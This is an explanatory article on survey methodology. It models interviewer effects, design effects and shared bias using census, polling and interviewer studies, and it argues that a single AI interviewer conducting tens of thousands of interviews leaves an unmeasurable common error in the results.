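# Correlated instrument bias when one AI system studies much of a population

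## Interviewers as a source of error, and why many of them partly cancel

To learn what a population values, researchers have to question people, sort their answers into categories and summarize them. Until recently, a large survey needed dozens or hundreds of interviewers, then coders to categorize the answers, then analysts, and each of these people distorted the results in a slightly different way. One AI system can now do all of these jobs for a large population. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used an AI interviewer to conduct about 81,000 interviews.

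Correlated instrument bias, or shared error, is an error that skews many records in the same direction because they all passed through the same instrument. An instrument is anything that turns a person's views into data, such as a questionnaire, an interviewer, a coder, or an AI system doing any of these jobs. Knowing how far the errors of many human interviewers cancel helps in judging how much difference a single AI system makes.

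Bathroom scales show both random error and bias. Someone who steps on a scale five times may get readings of 70.1, 69.8, 70.3, 69.9 and 70.0 kilograms. This scatter is random error, and averaging the readings reduces it. If the scale also reads two kilograms too high every time, that is bias, and averaging does not reduce it however many readings are taken. If a town weighs its residents on a hundred scales, some of which read slightly high and others slightly low, these biases mostly cancel in the town's average. They do not cancel if all hundred scales came from one factory with the same fault.

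Interviewers resemble the hundred scales. An interviewer effect is the change in an answer caused by who or what asks the question. A respondent may soften an opinion for one interviewer but not another, or an interviewer may reword a question or prompt too eagerly. Davis, Couper and colleagues (2009), in *Interviewer effects in public health surveys*, expect such effects particularly on racial attitudes, sensitive behavior and other topics where people like to give answers that reflect well on them. Many questions about values are of this kind.

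### A model of the error in an answer

Let y_ij stand for the answer that person i gives to interviewer j, on a scale from 0 to 100. It has four parts:

y_ij = t_i + c + b_j + e_ij

Here t_i is person i's true view, and c is the error common to all interviewers, such as people's tendency to sound more generous in front of a stranger. The term b_j is the error specific to interviewer j, measured as a departure from c. The b's average zero across the whole pool of possible interviewers because c already contains whatever they have in common. The last term, e_ij, is noise, such as a misheard word, a slip of the pen or a bad day.

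Suppose J interviewers each question m people, so that there are n = J × m interviews in all, and suppose chance alone decides who talks to whom. The average answer is then

average y = average t + c + (b_1 + b_2 + … + b_J)/J + average e

The noise is an average over n independent slips, so its variance is the variance of one slip divided by n, which soon becomes negligible as n grows. The errors peculiar to each interviewer average out in the same way, but there are only J of them. If each has variance σ_b², their sum has variance J × σ_b², and dividing the sum by J divides the variance by J², which leaves σ_b²/J. The typical size of the error therefore shrinks as one over the square root of J. The common error c does not shrink, because the average of J copies of c is still c.

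Putting the parts together gives the expected squared error of the survey's average:

mean squared error = c² + σ_b²/J + σ_w²/n

The last variance, σ_w², is the spread among people who talk to the same interviewer, which includes their real differences and the noise. In an invented example, the common error is 3 points, the typical peculiar error is 5 points, the typical spread among one interviewer's respondents is 30 points, and each interviewer completes 35 interviews.

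| Interviewers | Interviews | Error from interviewers' peculiarities | Error from sampling and noise | Common error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 350 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 3,500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 35,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Increasing the number of interviewers from ten to a hundred reduces the error a good deal, but increasing it to a thousand makes almost no difference, because by then nearly all of the error is shared by every interviewer.

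The common error is also hard to see. Subtracting one interviewer's average from another's estimates the difference between their b's, but c cancels, so an interviewing staff can agree perfectly and still be wrong by the same amount. This does no harm in comparisons between men and women, or between this year and last, if c is the same for both. *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953), the product of more than five years of experiments under Herbert Hyman at the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) in Chicago, defends constant errors on the ground that much opinion research concerns differences between groups, which a constant error often leaves unchanged. That defense fails when the error is larger for one group than for another.

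### The intra-interviewer correlation and the design effect

Survey researchers express the size of the peculiar errors as a proportion. The intra-interviewer correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance in answers that lies between interviewers:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

In the invented example it is 25/925, or about 0.03. It would be zero if interviewers obtained the same average from comparable people, and one if the answer depended only on the interviewer.

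So small a share looks harmless, but each interviewer's error enters the data many times. The variance of the survey's average, leaving the constant c aside, is σ_b²/J + σ_w²/n. Writing σ² for the total variance, and using n = J × m, this becomes

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

The first factor, σ²/n, is the variance the survey average would have if every respondent had a different interviewer. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which is how much interviewer variance inflates the variance of the average. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)*, a University of Michigan guide for surveys that span several countries, treats the difference between the two sample sizes as lost information, and adds that coders, editors and supervisors also produce correlated errors. The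 formula is the same whichever job the shared person did.

*The anchoring method*, a 2022 paper in *Survey Methodology*, gives a standard example. With 35 interviews per interviewer and a ρ of 0.03, the design effect is 1 + 0.03 × 34 = 2.02. A survey of 3,500 people by 100 interviewers is therefore about as precise as one of 1,730 people who each had their own interviewer. Its standard errors are about 40% larger than the usual formulas give. An analyst who ignores this will report differences that were caused by a few interviewers.

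Suppose the survey's budget allows for one improvement. Doubling the number of interviews to 7,000 with the same 100 interviewers raises the design effect to 3.07 and the effective sample size to about 2,280. Keeping to 3,500 interviews but using 200 interviewers lowers the design effect to about 1.5 and gives a slightly larger effective sample size, about 2,340, with half the interviews. *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* argues more generally that where interviewers cause the variance inflation, spending money on more interviewers, or on training them, can do more good than spending it on a larger sample. However many interviews a fixed staff conducts, the effective sample size cannot rise above J/ρ, which is about 3,300 for 100 interviewers and a ρ of 0.03.

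These formulas do not include c. The design effect corrects for differences among interviewers but not for an error they all make.

### What researchers have measured

The best-known telephone figures come from Groves and Magilavy (1986), in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*. They pooled nine surveys conducted over six years at the Survey Research Center, because one survey with 30 to 40 interviewers was too small to give a stable estimate of ρ. Each survey's mean ρ, taken over 25 to 55 variables, fell between 0.002 and 0.02. *The anchoring method* calculates that this range gives a design effect between 1.04 and 1.38 when interviewers average 20 interviews each, and between 1.10 and 1.98 when they average 50. Groves and Magilavy found little difference between factual and attitude questions, though one might expect interviewers to affect only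 answers about attitudes. They also found that changes in interviewing technique reduced the effects.

Later work has found a wider range of values, but the typical value has changed little. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020) report published values from 0.001 to 0.20 or more, with medians typically below 0.02. Correlations can be far higher for physical measurements than for questions. Cernat and Sakshaug (2021) found correlations of around 0.30 when interviewers measured respondents' bodies, which would produce a design effect of about 15 if each interviewer did 50 interviews.

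Interviewer effects are harder to study in face-to-face surveys because an interviewer usually works in one neighborhood, so similar answers may reflect the interviewer or just the resemblance between neighbors. Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, separated the two in a German survey on fear of crime. Members of their research group collected addresses in 160 areas and divided them at random between separate surveys, each of which sent its own interviewer. The analysis covered 264 interviewers and 2,280 respondents in 132 of the areas. Across 118 items, the median design effect for interviewers and neighborhoods combined was about 2.0. For the median item, interviewers accounted for 82% of the variance from the two sources.

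Interviewers accounted for less than 13% of that variance for home ownership, but 67% for the distance to the nearest train station. People know whether they own their home, and owners live near other owners. The station question is also factual, but few people know the distance offhand. Schnell and Kreuter attribute the difference to how firmly respondents have an answer in mind. Those who are unsure what a question means, or have never thought about it, look to the interviewer for help, and interviewers help in different ways. If this explanation is right, open questions about what matters most in life should be vulnerable to interviewer effects, at least among people who have never had to put it into words.

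The most striking case is the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a very large annual telephone survey that the US Centers for Disease Control sponsors and that supplies health figures for each state. Elliott and West (2015), whose results *The anchoring method* reports, calculated state-level inflation factors of 10 or more for items such as average self-rated health. At a factor of 10, a state sample of 5,000 carries as much information as 500 independent interviews. They found no sign that any substantial share of the more than 1,000 manuscripts published from these data had taken interviewers into account. The factors may be somewhat too high, because the estimates did not fully separate interviewer effects from differences between the people each interviewer happened to reach.

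Interviewers' manner and persistence also affect who agrees to talk, which complicates much of the literature. West and Olson (2010), in *How Much of Interviewer Variance Is Really Nonresponse Error Variance?*, studied a telephone survey of people whose divorce records gave the true answers, so they could separate false reports from differences in who responded. Where interviewers' averages differed substantially, the difference could come from which people each interviewer had persuaded to take part. A high ρ therefore doesn't prove that interviewers changed anyone's answers. The distinction makes little difference to the survey's average, since both kinds of error vary by interviewer and both shrink as the number of interviewers grows.

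### Errors that interviewers share

All of these figures describe b, the part that varies. The idea that human errors cancel also assumes that c is small. Survey researchers had doubts about that assumption from early on.

In the 1940s the opinion researcher Hadley Cantril and the statistician Frederick Mosteller proposed using equal numbers of interviewers on each side of an issue so that the effects of their political leanings would cancel. In an example from NORC, 60% of the interviewers are Republicans and 40% are Democrats. The Republicans obtain 57% pro-Republican answers and the Democrats 47%, so the overall survey result is 53%. If each group shifts answers five points toward its own side, the true figure is 52%, which is the result an evenly split staff would obtain.

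Interviewers' opposing biases cancel fully only if they are equally strong, and NORC found a case in which they were not. On one question, interviewers who held the majority opinion recorded too many answers in their own category, while those in the minority mostly recorded too many "don't know" answers. As a result, the survey as a whole leaned toward the majority. A balanced staff was also hard to hire, because the people who took interviewing jobs were much alike. Across five American survey organizations of the time, 74% of interviewers were women, 78% had at least some college education and about 98% were white.

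An experiment that NORC ran in Memphis in April 1942 shows how a uniform staff can distort data. About 1,000 Black residents answered questions about the war, with roughly half randomly assigned to Black interviewers and half to white ones. When asked whether the Army was fair to Black people, 35% of those with Black interviewers said it was not, compared with 11% of those with white interviewers. The share who said that winning the war mattered more than democracy at home was 39% with Black interviewers and 62% with white ones. Even reported car ownership differed, at 20% with Black interviewers and 13% with white ones. The experiment could detect these gaps only because it used both kinds of interviewer. In a national poll with an almost entirely white staff, most of the same distortion would have appeared in nearly every interview with a Black respondent, and comparing interviewers would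 not have revealed it. It would also have made Black and white opinion look more alike than they were, since it pushed Black respondents' answers toward what white people considered proper.

The mere presence of an interviewer can have a similar effect. NORC reviews a study by Albert Ellis in which 69 college students answered 60 questions about love and family, first in an interview and a year later on a questionnaire. The questionnaire drew less flattering answers on 55 of the 60 questions. For example, 37 students said in the interview that they had loved their mother "very dearly", but 25 said so on the questionnaire. Some of the students may have changed during the year. In another study, workers at a utility company also expressed less dissatisfaction in personal interviews than on anonymous forms, and the gap was larger among manual workers than among office staff.

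But the pressure to look respectable does not always make answers worse. After aircraft dropped civil defense leaflets over Salt Lake City, researchers asked residents whether they had mailed back the attached postcard. The same proportion said they had in person as by telephone, but records of the returned cards confirmed 80% of the face-to-face claims and only 16% of the telephone claims. People apparently find it harder to make up a good deed face to face. Other comparisons in the NORC volume found no clear difference between methods. So c is real on some subjects and negligible on others, and its direction is not always easy to guess.

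Training that makes interviewers consistent can also make them consistently wrong. In 1929 L. J. O'Rourke of the US Civil Service Commission described a course for 30 examiners who had to rate 4,000 candidates for jobs as prohibition officers. Before the course, no more than 47% of the examiners agreed on a rating for any of three practice candidates. By the fifteenth candidate, 90% did. That is an excellent result if the Commission had the right idea of a good officer, but if it had the wrong one, the course spread the mistake to nearly everyone. In the model, training pulls the b's toward zero and may leave c unchanged or move it. NORC saw the same danger in dismissing interviewers whose results stood out, because without an outside check on who was right, a survey organization could end up with no variability and a "homogeneously bad staff".

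Olson and colleagues draw the same distinction in their modern review. They write that even where ρ is small, interviewers' sex, race, age, education or expectations can bias the answers, because an interviewer brings these fixed traits to every conversation.

### Election polls that miss together

Researchers can measure a shared error only if they know the true value, which they never do for most opinions. Elections are an exception, because the vote gives the correct figure a few days or weeks after the polls. Many organizations poll the same race, so researchers can separate the error the organizations share from the errors specific to each. The polling organization takes the place of the interviewer in the model.

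Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), separated shared bias from scatter in 4,221 polls taken in the last three weeks of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. They modelled a separate bias for each election, shared by all its polls, and treated the remaining scatter as variance. The typical poll missed by about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what its stated margin of error implied. The shared bias averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races, about as large as the error from random sampling. Averaging many polls removes the scatter, but the shared bias, they write, "persists unchanged".

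Doubling every margin of error would not work as a general rule, because bias does not depend on sample size and no fixed multiple can be right for both small polls and large ones. A reader raised this objection in a January 2026 discussion of the study, below the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026), and Andrew Gelman, one of the study's authors, agreed. In a poll of 800 people the shared error may be comparable to the sampling error, but in a survey of 80,000 it would be many times larger than the sampling error.

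Variety among pollsters has done little to cancel errors in recent elections. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) reports that late polls overstated the Democrats' margin by 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 points in 2020 and 2.7 points in 2024. The firms differed in how they found respondents, questioned them and weighted the results, but most of these choices had little to do with the size of the error. The 2024 polls were also unusually close together. The task force tested whether firms had adjusted their numbers to match their competitors and found no evidence of it. More likely, the spread narrowed because many firms weighted by party and past vote, a shared method that allowed polls to agree closely and still err in the same direction.

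In November 2026 the polls again missed together, this time in the opposite direction. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) reports that polls understated the Democratic margin in 26 of 27 races for Senate and governor. The average understatement across all 27 was about 4 points. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, attributes most of the miss to the models pollsters use to predict who will vote, and finds that the models relying most on people's past voting were the furthest off. In his view, the samples were mostly sound, but many pollsters then made a similar assumption about who would vote.

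The main suspected causes of polling error are turnout models, hard-to-reach voters and people who decline to answer, and interviewers play a small part if any. The polls therefore cannot be used to estimate the error that human interviewers share. They do show that organizations with separate staffs, which compete for accuracy and can check their polls against the election result, still share an error of a couple of points in a typical state race.

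Polling errors also tend to cancel across elections, which averaging within one survey cannot achieve. Over all 608 elections the errors centered close to zero, and AAPOR notes that since the 1930s polls have underestimated each party about equally often. The errors pollsters share in one year tend to change with the candidates and the electorate, and pollsters revise their methods after each failure. A survey of values cannot be corrected this way, because no vote reveals what people really value. With enough interviewers, their individual errors will mostly cancel, but the errors that come from their common background, their training and the mere presence of a listener remain in the average, usually at an unknown size.

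## Why the effect of a single AI interviewer stays in the average

When one AI system conducts every interview in a study, the number of interviewers in the error model, J, is 1. The average answer is then

average y = average t + c + b_1 + average e

The individual errors of a hundred interviewers would mostly cancel in the average, leaving an error with an expected square of σ_b²/100. With a single AI interviewer, nothing offsets b_1, so its expected square is σ_b². More interviews reduce noise and sampling error but not b_1, because it is the same in every interview.

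### The limit on the effective sample size

If one interviewer does all n interviews, the number per interviewer, m, equals n. Dividing n by the design effect gives

effective sample size = n / [1 + ρ(n − 1)]

When ρn is much larger than 1, this expression is close to 1/ρ, which is the fixed-staff ceiling of J/ρ when J = 1. The table uses ρ = 0.01, which is within the range Groves and Magilavy found in telephone surveys.

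| Interviews by one interviewer | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 99 |
| 80,000 | 801 | 100 |

The last 70,000 interviews add less than one to the effective sample size. The ceiling would be 500 if ρ were 0.002, the bottom of Groves and Magilavy's range, and 50 if ρ were 0.02, the top. This ceiling applies to estimates of an average level, such as how much a population trusts its government, but not to comparisons between groups whose answers the interviewer shifts equally.

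The figure of 100 is only an illustration. It assumes that the AI is drawn at random from a pool of interviewers who differ as much as human interviewers do, but no AI system comes from such a pool. An AI's error could be much larger than a typical person's, or much smaller, which would make the ceiling too pessimistic. A more natural pool might be all the AI models the researchers could have used. Its ρ would reflect how much those models' averages differ when they interview comparable people, which studies of human interviewers don't measure.

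### Why one interviewer gives no estimate of ρ

Researchers estimate ρ by comparing interviewers. *Evaluating Censuses of Population and Housing* (Magnani, Cowan and colleagues, 1985), a US Census Bureau manual, gives an example with two enumerators, the census term for interviewers. The office divides 400 people between them at random, a procedure called interpenetration. One enumerator records 20% of her people as aged 14 or less, and the other records 45%. Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap between random halves of the same population. Subtracting the part that chance explains gives a ρ of 0.137, which the manual calls enormous.

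If the office had employed only the first enumerator, it would have reported that 20% of the population were children, and if it had employed only the second, 45%. Either way, the office could not have told from its records whether the district had that many children or the enumerator had misjudged people's ages.

The formula for interviewer variance fails in the same way. It begins by summing the squared gaps between each interviewer's average and the overall average, then dividing by J − 1. With one interviewer, the only gap and the divisor are both zero, so the result is undefined.

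A larger sample cannot separate true opinion from interviewer error, because different combinations of the two produce identical data. Suppose an AI interviewer obtains an average of 4.95 on a 7-point scale. The true average could be 4.60, with the AI raising answers by 0.35. It could also be 4.95 with no error, or 5.25 with the AI lowering answers by 0.30. Statisticians call the true average non-identifiable in this case, because different values of it fit the data equally well, however much data there is.

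Face-to-face surveys have a milder version of this problem when each interviewer works in a single neighborhood. *The anchoring method* points out that researchers can still calculate a valid standard error for such a survey's average by treating each neighborhood as a cluster, because the variation between neighborhoods then includes the variation between interviewers. When one AI interviews everyone, there is only one cluster, so this remedy is not available either.

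Many of the usual checks on data quality measure only the noise. Comparing random halves of the records tests whether the sample is large enough, but both halves contain the interviewer's error. Repeating some of the interviews has a similar limitation. Magnani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reinterview. In one, the census office asks the same questions again in the same way, which measures how consistent the answers are. In the other, it uses a better method to come closer to the truth. An AI that interviewed 1,000 people a second time would be doing the first kind. If it got nearly the same answers, they would be consistent, but they could all be wrong by the same amount.

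To measure bias in recorded ages, the manual's example compares 1,000 census answers with birth records. The share of people under 14 was 29.0% in the census and 30.4% in the birth records. In a country of 20 million, a bias of 1.4 percentage points would mean an undercount of 280,000 children. A study of values has no birth records to check against, so it needs a second instrument, which will have its own errors.

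### A worked example

Suppose a population's true average on a 7-point question is 4.60, the standard deviation of the answers is 2, and an AI interviewer raises every answer by 0.35 points. Researchers have measured a shift of 0.35 points in an experiment with an AI interviewer, so the size is realistic. The usual standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of interviews. The intervals in the table assume that the sample average equals its expected value of 4.95.

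| Interviews | Reported standard error | Reported 95% interval | Typical true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 4.56 to 5.34 | 0.40 |
| 3,500 | 0.034 | 4.88 to 5.02 | 0.35 |
| 80,000 | 0.007 | 4.94 to 4.96 | 0.35 |

With 100 interviews, the interval is wide enough to include the true average of 4.60. With 3,500, the interval ends well below it, and with 80,000, the true average is about 50 standard errors from the estimate. The extra interviews narrow the interval around the wrong number. In this example, the sampling error shrinks to the size of the bias at 33 interviews, and after that the bias is larger.

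Suppose 100 human interviewers conduct 35 interviews each, with a ρ of 0.03 and no common bias. The interviewer variance is 0.03 × 4, or 0.12, so a typical interviewer shifts answers by about 0.35 points, about as much as the AI does. Some raise the answers and others lower them, so averaging across all 100 reduces this error to about 0.035 points. Adding the sampling error brings the standard error to about 0.05, one-seventh of the AI's error, with less than a twentieth as many interviews.

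### When the AI is the better instrument

That comparison favors the humans, because it gives the AI a bias and assumes that the humans have none in common. A fair comparison allows for both. Let c_H be the bias that the human interviewers share and a the AI's total bias, which takes the place of c + b_1. The expected squared errors are

human interviewers: c_H² + σ_b²/J + sampling variance

one AI interviewer: a² + sampling variance

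The AI is the better instrument whenever its total is smaller. The next table compares the 100 interviewers and their 3,500 interviews with an AI that conducts 80,000 and has a bias of 0.35.

| Common human bias | Typical error of the human survey | Typical error of the AI survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

When the human staff is large, its typical error is close to its common bias, so the comparison depends on which is smaller, a or c_H, and hardly at all on the number of interviews. The common human bias can be very large. If the Black residents in NORC's Memphis experiment were candid with Black interviewers about the Army, an all-white staff would have missed the true figure by about 24 points. An AI with an error of 10 points would have been far more accurate than such a staff of any size.

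The AI also compares well with a small human staff. If a single researcher drawn from the same pool as the hundred conducts 40 interviews, the typical error is about 0.47 even with no common bias, because no other interviewers offset the researcher's own bias of 0.35 and 40 people are a small sample. Much research based on long interviews relies on one or two interviewers, so it already has the problem of a single instrument, along with a large sampling error.

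The AI survey can also be more accurate for small groups. Suppose researchers want a separate average for each of 160 equally large regions. The human survey has about 22 interviews per region, which gives a typical error of about 0.43 from sampling alone. The AI survey has 500 per region and a typical error of 0.36, nearly all of it bias. The AI survey therefore gives better regional averages, even though the human survey gives a better national one. If the AI's bias is the same in every region, it also cancels out in comparisons between regions, so the AI survey's comparisons would be much more precise than the human survey's.

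Magnani and colleagues found a similar difference between large and small populations. They considered a trait that half the population has, with each enumerator covering 1,000 people. In a village of 5,000, a ρ of only 0.0005 adds as much error to the total as a bias of 1%. In a city of a million, ρ would have to reach 0.1. A village has so few enumerators that their errors cancel little, so a more consistent instrument helps a good deal. In the city those errors mostly cancel anyway, and greater consistency does little about the bias that remains.

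Statisticians at the US Census Bureau learned early that a large count may be less accurate than a small sample. *Measuring the Accuracy of Enumerative Surveys*, a paper on the Bureau's methods, notes that a small survey with careful training and follow-up is sometimes the most accurate source. Its lower non-sampling error can more than offset its higher sampling error. By the same reasoning, a few thousand interviews by a well-trained and varied staff can be more accurate than 80,000 by an AI. But the staff has to stay well trained as it grows. *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* warns that interviewer variance may increase if hiring more interviewers leaves less money for training or supervision.

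Even where the two surveys are equally accurate, the human one can give a better account of its uncertainty. With random assignment, its analysts can estimate σ_b² and include it in the margin of error, though they will still miss c_H. The AI survey's margin of error includes none of a. Only experiments can show how large a is. People may be franker with a machine than with a stranger, which would make it small, or the machine may ask leading questions, which would make it large.

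### Printed questionnaires already put the same questions to everyone

Survey researchers have long used a single instrument for whole populations. A printed questionnaire gives everyone the same wording, so any slant in it affects every answer. Yet the US Census Bureau replaced many interviewers with one form to improve its data. Why, then, should a single AI interviewer cause more concern than a single form?

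The Bureau's decision followed experiments during the 1950 census in ten district offices in Ohio and Michigan. According to the National Academies' *Past Census Research Programs*, four of the offices assigned enumerators so that statisticians could study differences between enumerators. Other offices tried new procedures, including having people fill in the form themselves (self-enumeration). In Columbus, Ohio, and Lansing, Michigan, enumerators left questionnaires for residents to complete and mail back.

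Enumerators made many errors on all but the simplest questions, and an enumerator's errors were often consistent across a whole assignment. These errors were typically larger than the sampling errors, according to *Innovations in the Decennial Census of Population and Housing*, a history that a former Census Bureau employee wrote for the National Research Council. Bailer, in *Contributions to Statistical Methodology from the Federal Government*, calls the 1950 test of the interviewer-variance model a major factor in the move to a mail census.

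Self-enumeration first became a primary method in 1960, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About the 1960 Decennial Census*. The post office delivered forms to occupied homes, and enumerators collected them. By 1970 about 60% of households received and returned their forms by mail. Bailer reports that experiments in the 1960 and 1970 censuses showed a large reduction in interviewer variance where people completed the forms themselves. The 1960 study of enumerators' effects covered about a million people.

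Canada also switched to self-enumeration in 1971, partly because its 1961 census had shown that interviewer variance contributed substantially to total variance. Krótki and Hill (1978), in *A comparison of correlated response variance estimates*, compared the 1961, 1971 and 1976 censuses and found that self-enumeration had considerably reduced interviewer variance for almost every characteristic they examined, but had not eliminated it.

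In the error model, self-enumeration removes most of the b's. The effect of the questionnaire's wording remains in c, but it was already there when enumerators read out printed questions. The census therefore removed one source of error without adding a comparable one. An AI interviewer also removes the differences between interviewers, but it still reacts to what people tell it, and the effect of those reactions is added to the effect of any printed questions it asks.

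But giving up interviewers had drawbacks. *The Pros and Cons of "Self-Enumeration"* (Bogue, 1965) lists things a good enumerator can do that a form cannot, such as explain a term, notice that two answers conflict, or help someone remember a date. Recent censuses had each given enumerators a manual of about 100 pages on unusual cases, while householders had brief instructions at most. In a comparison of cities in 1960, occupation was missing for 4.4% of nonwhite residents where enumerators asked the questions, but for 10.1% of nonwhite workers where people filled in the forms themselves.

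In the 1960 census, a computer filled in some of the missing answers with values that fitted the other facts about the person. Bogue feared that this would "chop off the tails" of the distributions, since the people who left questions blank were often unusual. He suspected that self-enumeration had also put more people in the wrong category, but concluded that the evidence did not clearly favor either method.

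Bogue's list also supports much of the case for an AI interviewer. Such an interviewer can explain terms and ask about contradictions, as an enumerator does, but for everyone and without a hundred different personalities affecting the results. If its reactions were neutral, it would combine the form's main advantage with several of the enumerator's.

The wording of a fixed question can shift answers more than most interviewers do. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Since 1984 it has randomly assigned respondents different names for the same area of spending. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, analyzed 15 of these surveys, with about 29,300 respondents. The share who said the country spent too little was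 43.7 percentage points lower for "welfare" than for "assistance to the poor". That is nearly twice the gap between Black and white interviewers on the Army question in Memphis.

The effect was also stable, with a gap of between 38 and 47 points in every one of the 15 surveys. Other changes of wording had smaller effects. "Solving the problems of the big cities" drew 26.3 points more support than "assistance to big cities", while "the military, armaments, and defense" and "national defense" drew nearly equal support. The word "welfare" doesn't always matter. YouGov, a polling company, asked half its respondents about government "welfare" and the other half the same questions about government "assistance", and found no significant difference. Its questions were about the programs and the people who use them, not about how much to spend.

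Neither figure in the General Social Survey is simply the true one, since "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may bring different programs to mind. But two surveys that each used only one of these phrases would have given very different pictures of public opinion, however many people they interviewed. The objection is right that a single form can have a very large shared error.

A form's wording is fixed and public, so anyone who reads the results can see that the question used the word "welfare" and allow for it. Smith could measure the effect because the survey repeated the same two phrases for 20 years. An AI interviewer may begin with a fixed list of questions, but it composes its follow-ups from what each person has just said. No complete list of its questions exists before the study, so researchers cannot test each one in advance. Afterwards they can read the transcripts, which are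 often fuller than the record a human interviewer leaves, but they cannot see what the AI would have asked someone who had answered differently.

Researchers also cannot determine this effect by inspecting the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) treats language models as measurement instruments. It covers text coding, but the difficulties it describes also apply to interviewing. A model's behavior depends on billions of numerical weights that no one can interpret directly. Small changes in the instructions or settings can change the output slightly or substantially. A company may also alter a commercial model without announcing it, and the old version may no longer be available. If that happened between two rounds of a survey, the AI's bias would no longer cancel when the rounds are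 compared, and the change of model could look like a change in public opinion.

A form's next question also has the same wording whatever the person has just written. An AI interviewer may encourage one opinion and challenge another, or ask for reasons only when an answer is unexpected, so its effect can depend on what a person believes. The single number a in the error model is only the average of these effects, and it could be close to zero even if the interviewer distorts the answers of particular groups.

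### Random and tailored wording

An AI interviewer rarely words a follow-up exactly the same way twice, but this variety doesn't make 80,000 interviews equivalent to the work of 80,000 slightly different interviewers whose errors cancel. Part of the variety is random, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and the software usually picks among them by chance. The rest comes from the AI adapting its questions to each person.

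For the random part, suppose that the wording in interview i moves the answer by a + d_i. Here a is the average effect of all the wordings the model might produce, weighted by how often it produces them, and d_i is the departure from that average in this interview. The average answer is then

average y = average t + a + average d + average e

The d's are independent and center on zero, so their average shrinks toward zero as the number of interviews grows. The a is the same in every interview, so it stays in the average at full size.

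Suppose the AI follows up neutrally in 30% of interviews. In the other 70%, it responds warmly to positive answers, which raises the person's score by half a point. The average effect is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35 points. The effect has a standard deviation of 0.23 points across interviews, but the average over 80,000 interviews will almost certainly fall within 0.002 of 0.35. Random wording therefore makes the shared error more predictable but does not reduce it.

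Each of a hundred human interviewers has a separate average tendency, and the survey averages those tendencies. A single AI draws from the same set of probabilities in every new conversation. Making its output more random spreads the *d*'s more widely and may also change *a*, but there is no reason to expect *a* to move toward zero. To imitate a varied staff, researchers would have to vary the tendency by changing the instructions or using several models, and this helps only to the extent that the resulting errors differ.

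Random wording does let researchers estimate the half-point difference. If chance decides who receives the warm follow-up and who receives the neutral one, they can compare the two groups' answers. As with two human interviewers who disagree, the comparison alone would not show which wording gave the more accurate answers. It also cannot detect a slant present in every wording the model produces.

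Tailoring makes the AI's average effect depend on the person. If a(x) is that effect on people who have told the AI x, the error in the survey's average is the average of a(x) over everyone interviewed. If the AI raises young people's answers by 0.5 and older people's by 0.2, and the two groups are equally large, the error is again 0.35. The errors would cancel only if the AI lowered some people's answers by as much as it raised others', and adapting to each person does not ensure that. Even then the result might mislead, since an AI that moved high and low scorers toward the middle could leave the average correct while shrinking the differences between people.

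Tailoring can also reduce the error. Someone who misunderstands a question may answer a printed form wrongly but answer correctly after an explanation tailored to what they have said. Such explanations move a(x) closer to zero for the people who needed them. The benefit comes from asking each person better questions, so an AI that asked worse ones would increase the error just as widely.

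## How an AI interviewer's questions and follow-ups move answers

People rarely have a ready answer to every question about their views. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard account in which people interpret a question, recall some relevant considerations, weigh them and pick an answer. They tend to recall whatever is most recent and easiest to reach. An interviewer can therefore change an answer without arguing for anything, by bringing some considerations to mind and not others. If one AI system does this in the same way in every interview, the change becomes an error shared across the interviews.

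### One interview, step by step

Suppose an AI interviewer asks a woman about immigration, and at the end she rates a policy on a 7-point scale.

The opening question sets a respondent's starting point. "What do you think about immigration?" lets the respondent choose which aspect of immigration to discuss. If the AI instead asks whether undocumented immigrants who meet certain requirements should be able to stay, the respondent begins by thinking about requirements. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that lets researchers choose whether the system asks the main questions word for word or has a language model rephrase them to fit what the respondent has already said.

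Opening questions can still be very similar when a model writes new ones for each participant. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), an AI interviewer wrote ten new questions for each participant, one on each of ten psychological themes. The researchers had fixed the themes, so everyone began from the same ten subjects. On a scale of similarity in meaning where identical questions score 1, questions on the same theme scored 0.61 and questions on different themes scored 0.34. The order of questions also matters in any interview, including Anthropic's, because each answer gives the participant considerations to draw on in the next.

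The AI then chooses what to follow up on. The woman might say that immigrants do jobs nobody else wants, but that her town is short of housing. If the AI asks about jobs, she will recall more about jobs, and her rating may be more favorable than if the AI had asked about housing. The AI's instructions usually include a rule for choosing. The interviewer in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* looked for statements that were unclear, inconsistent, emotionally charged or characteristic of the person, and quoted them back. An AI following such a rule spends extra time on contradictions and strong feelings in every interview.

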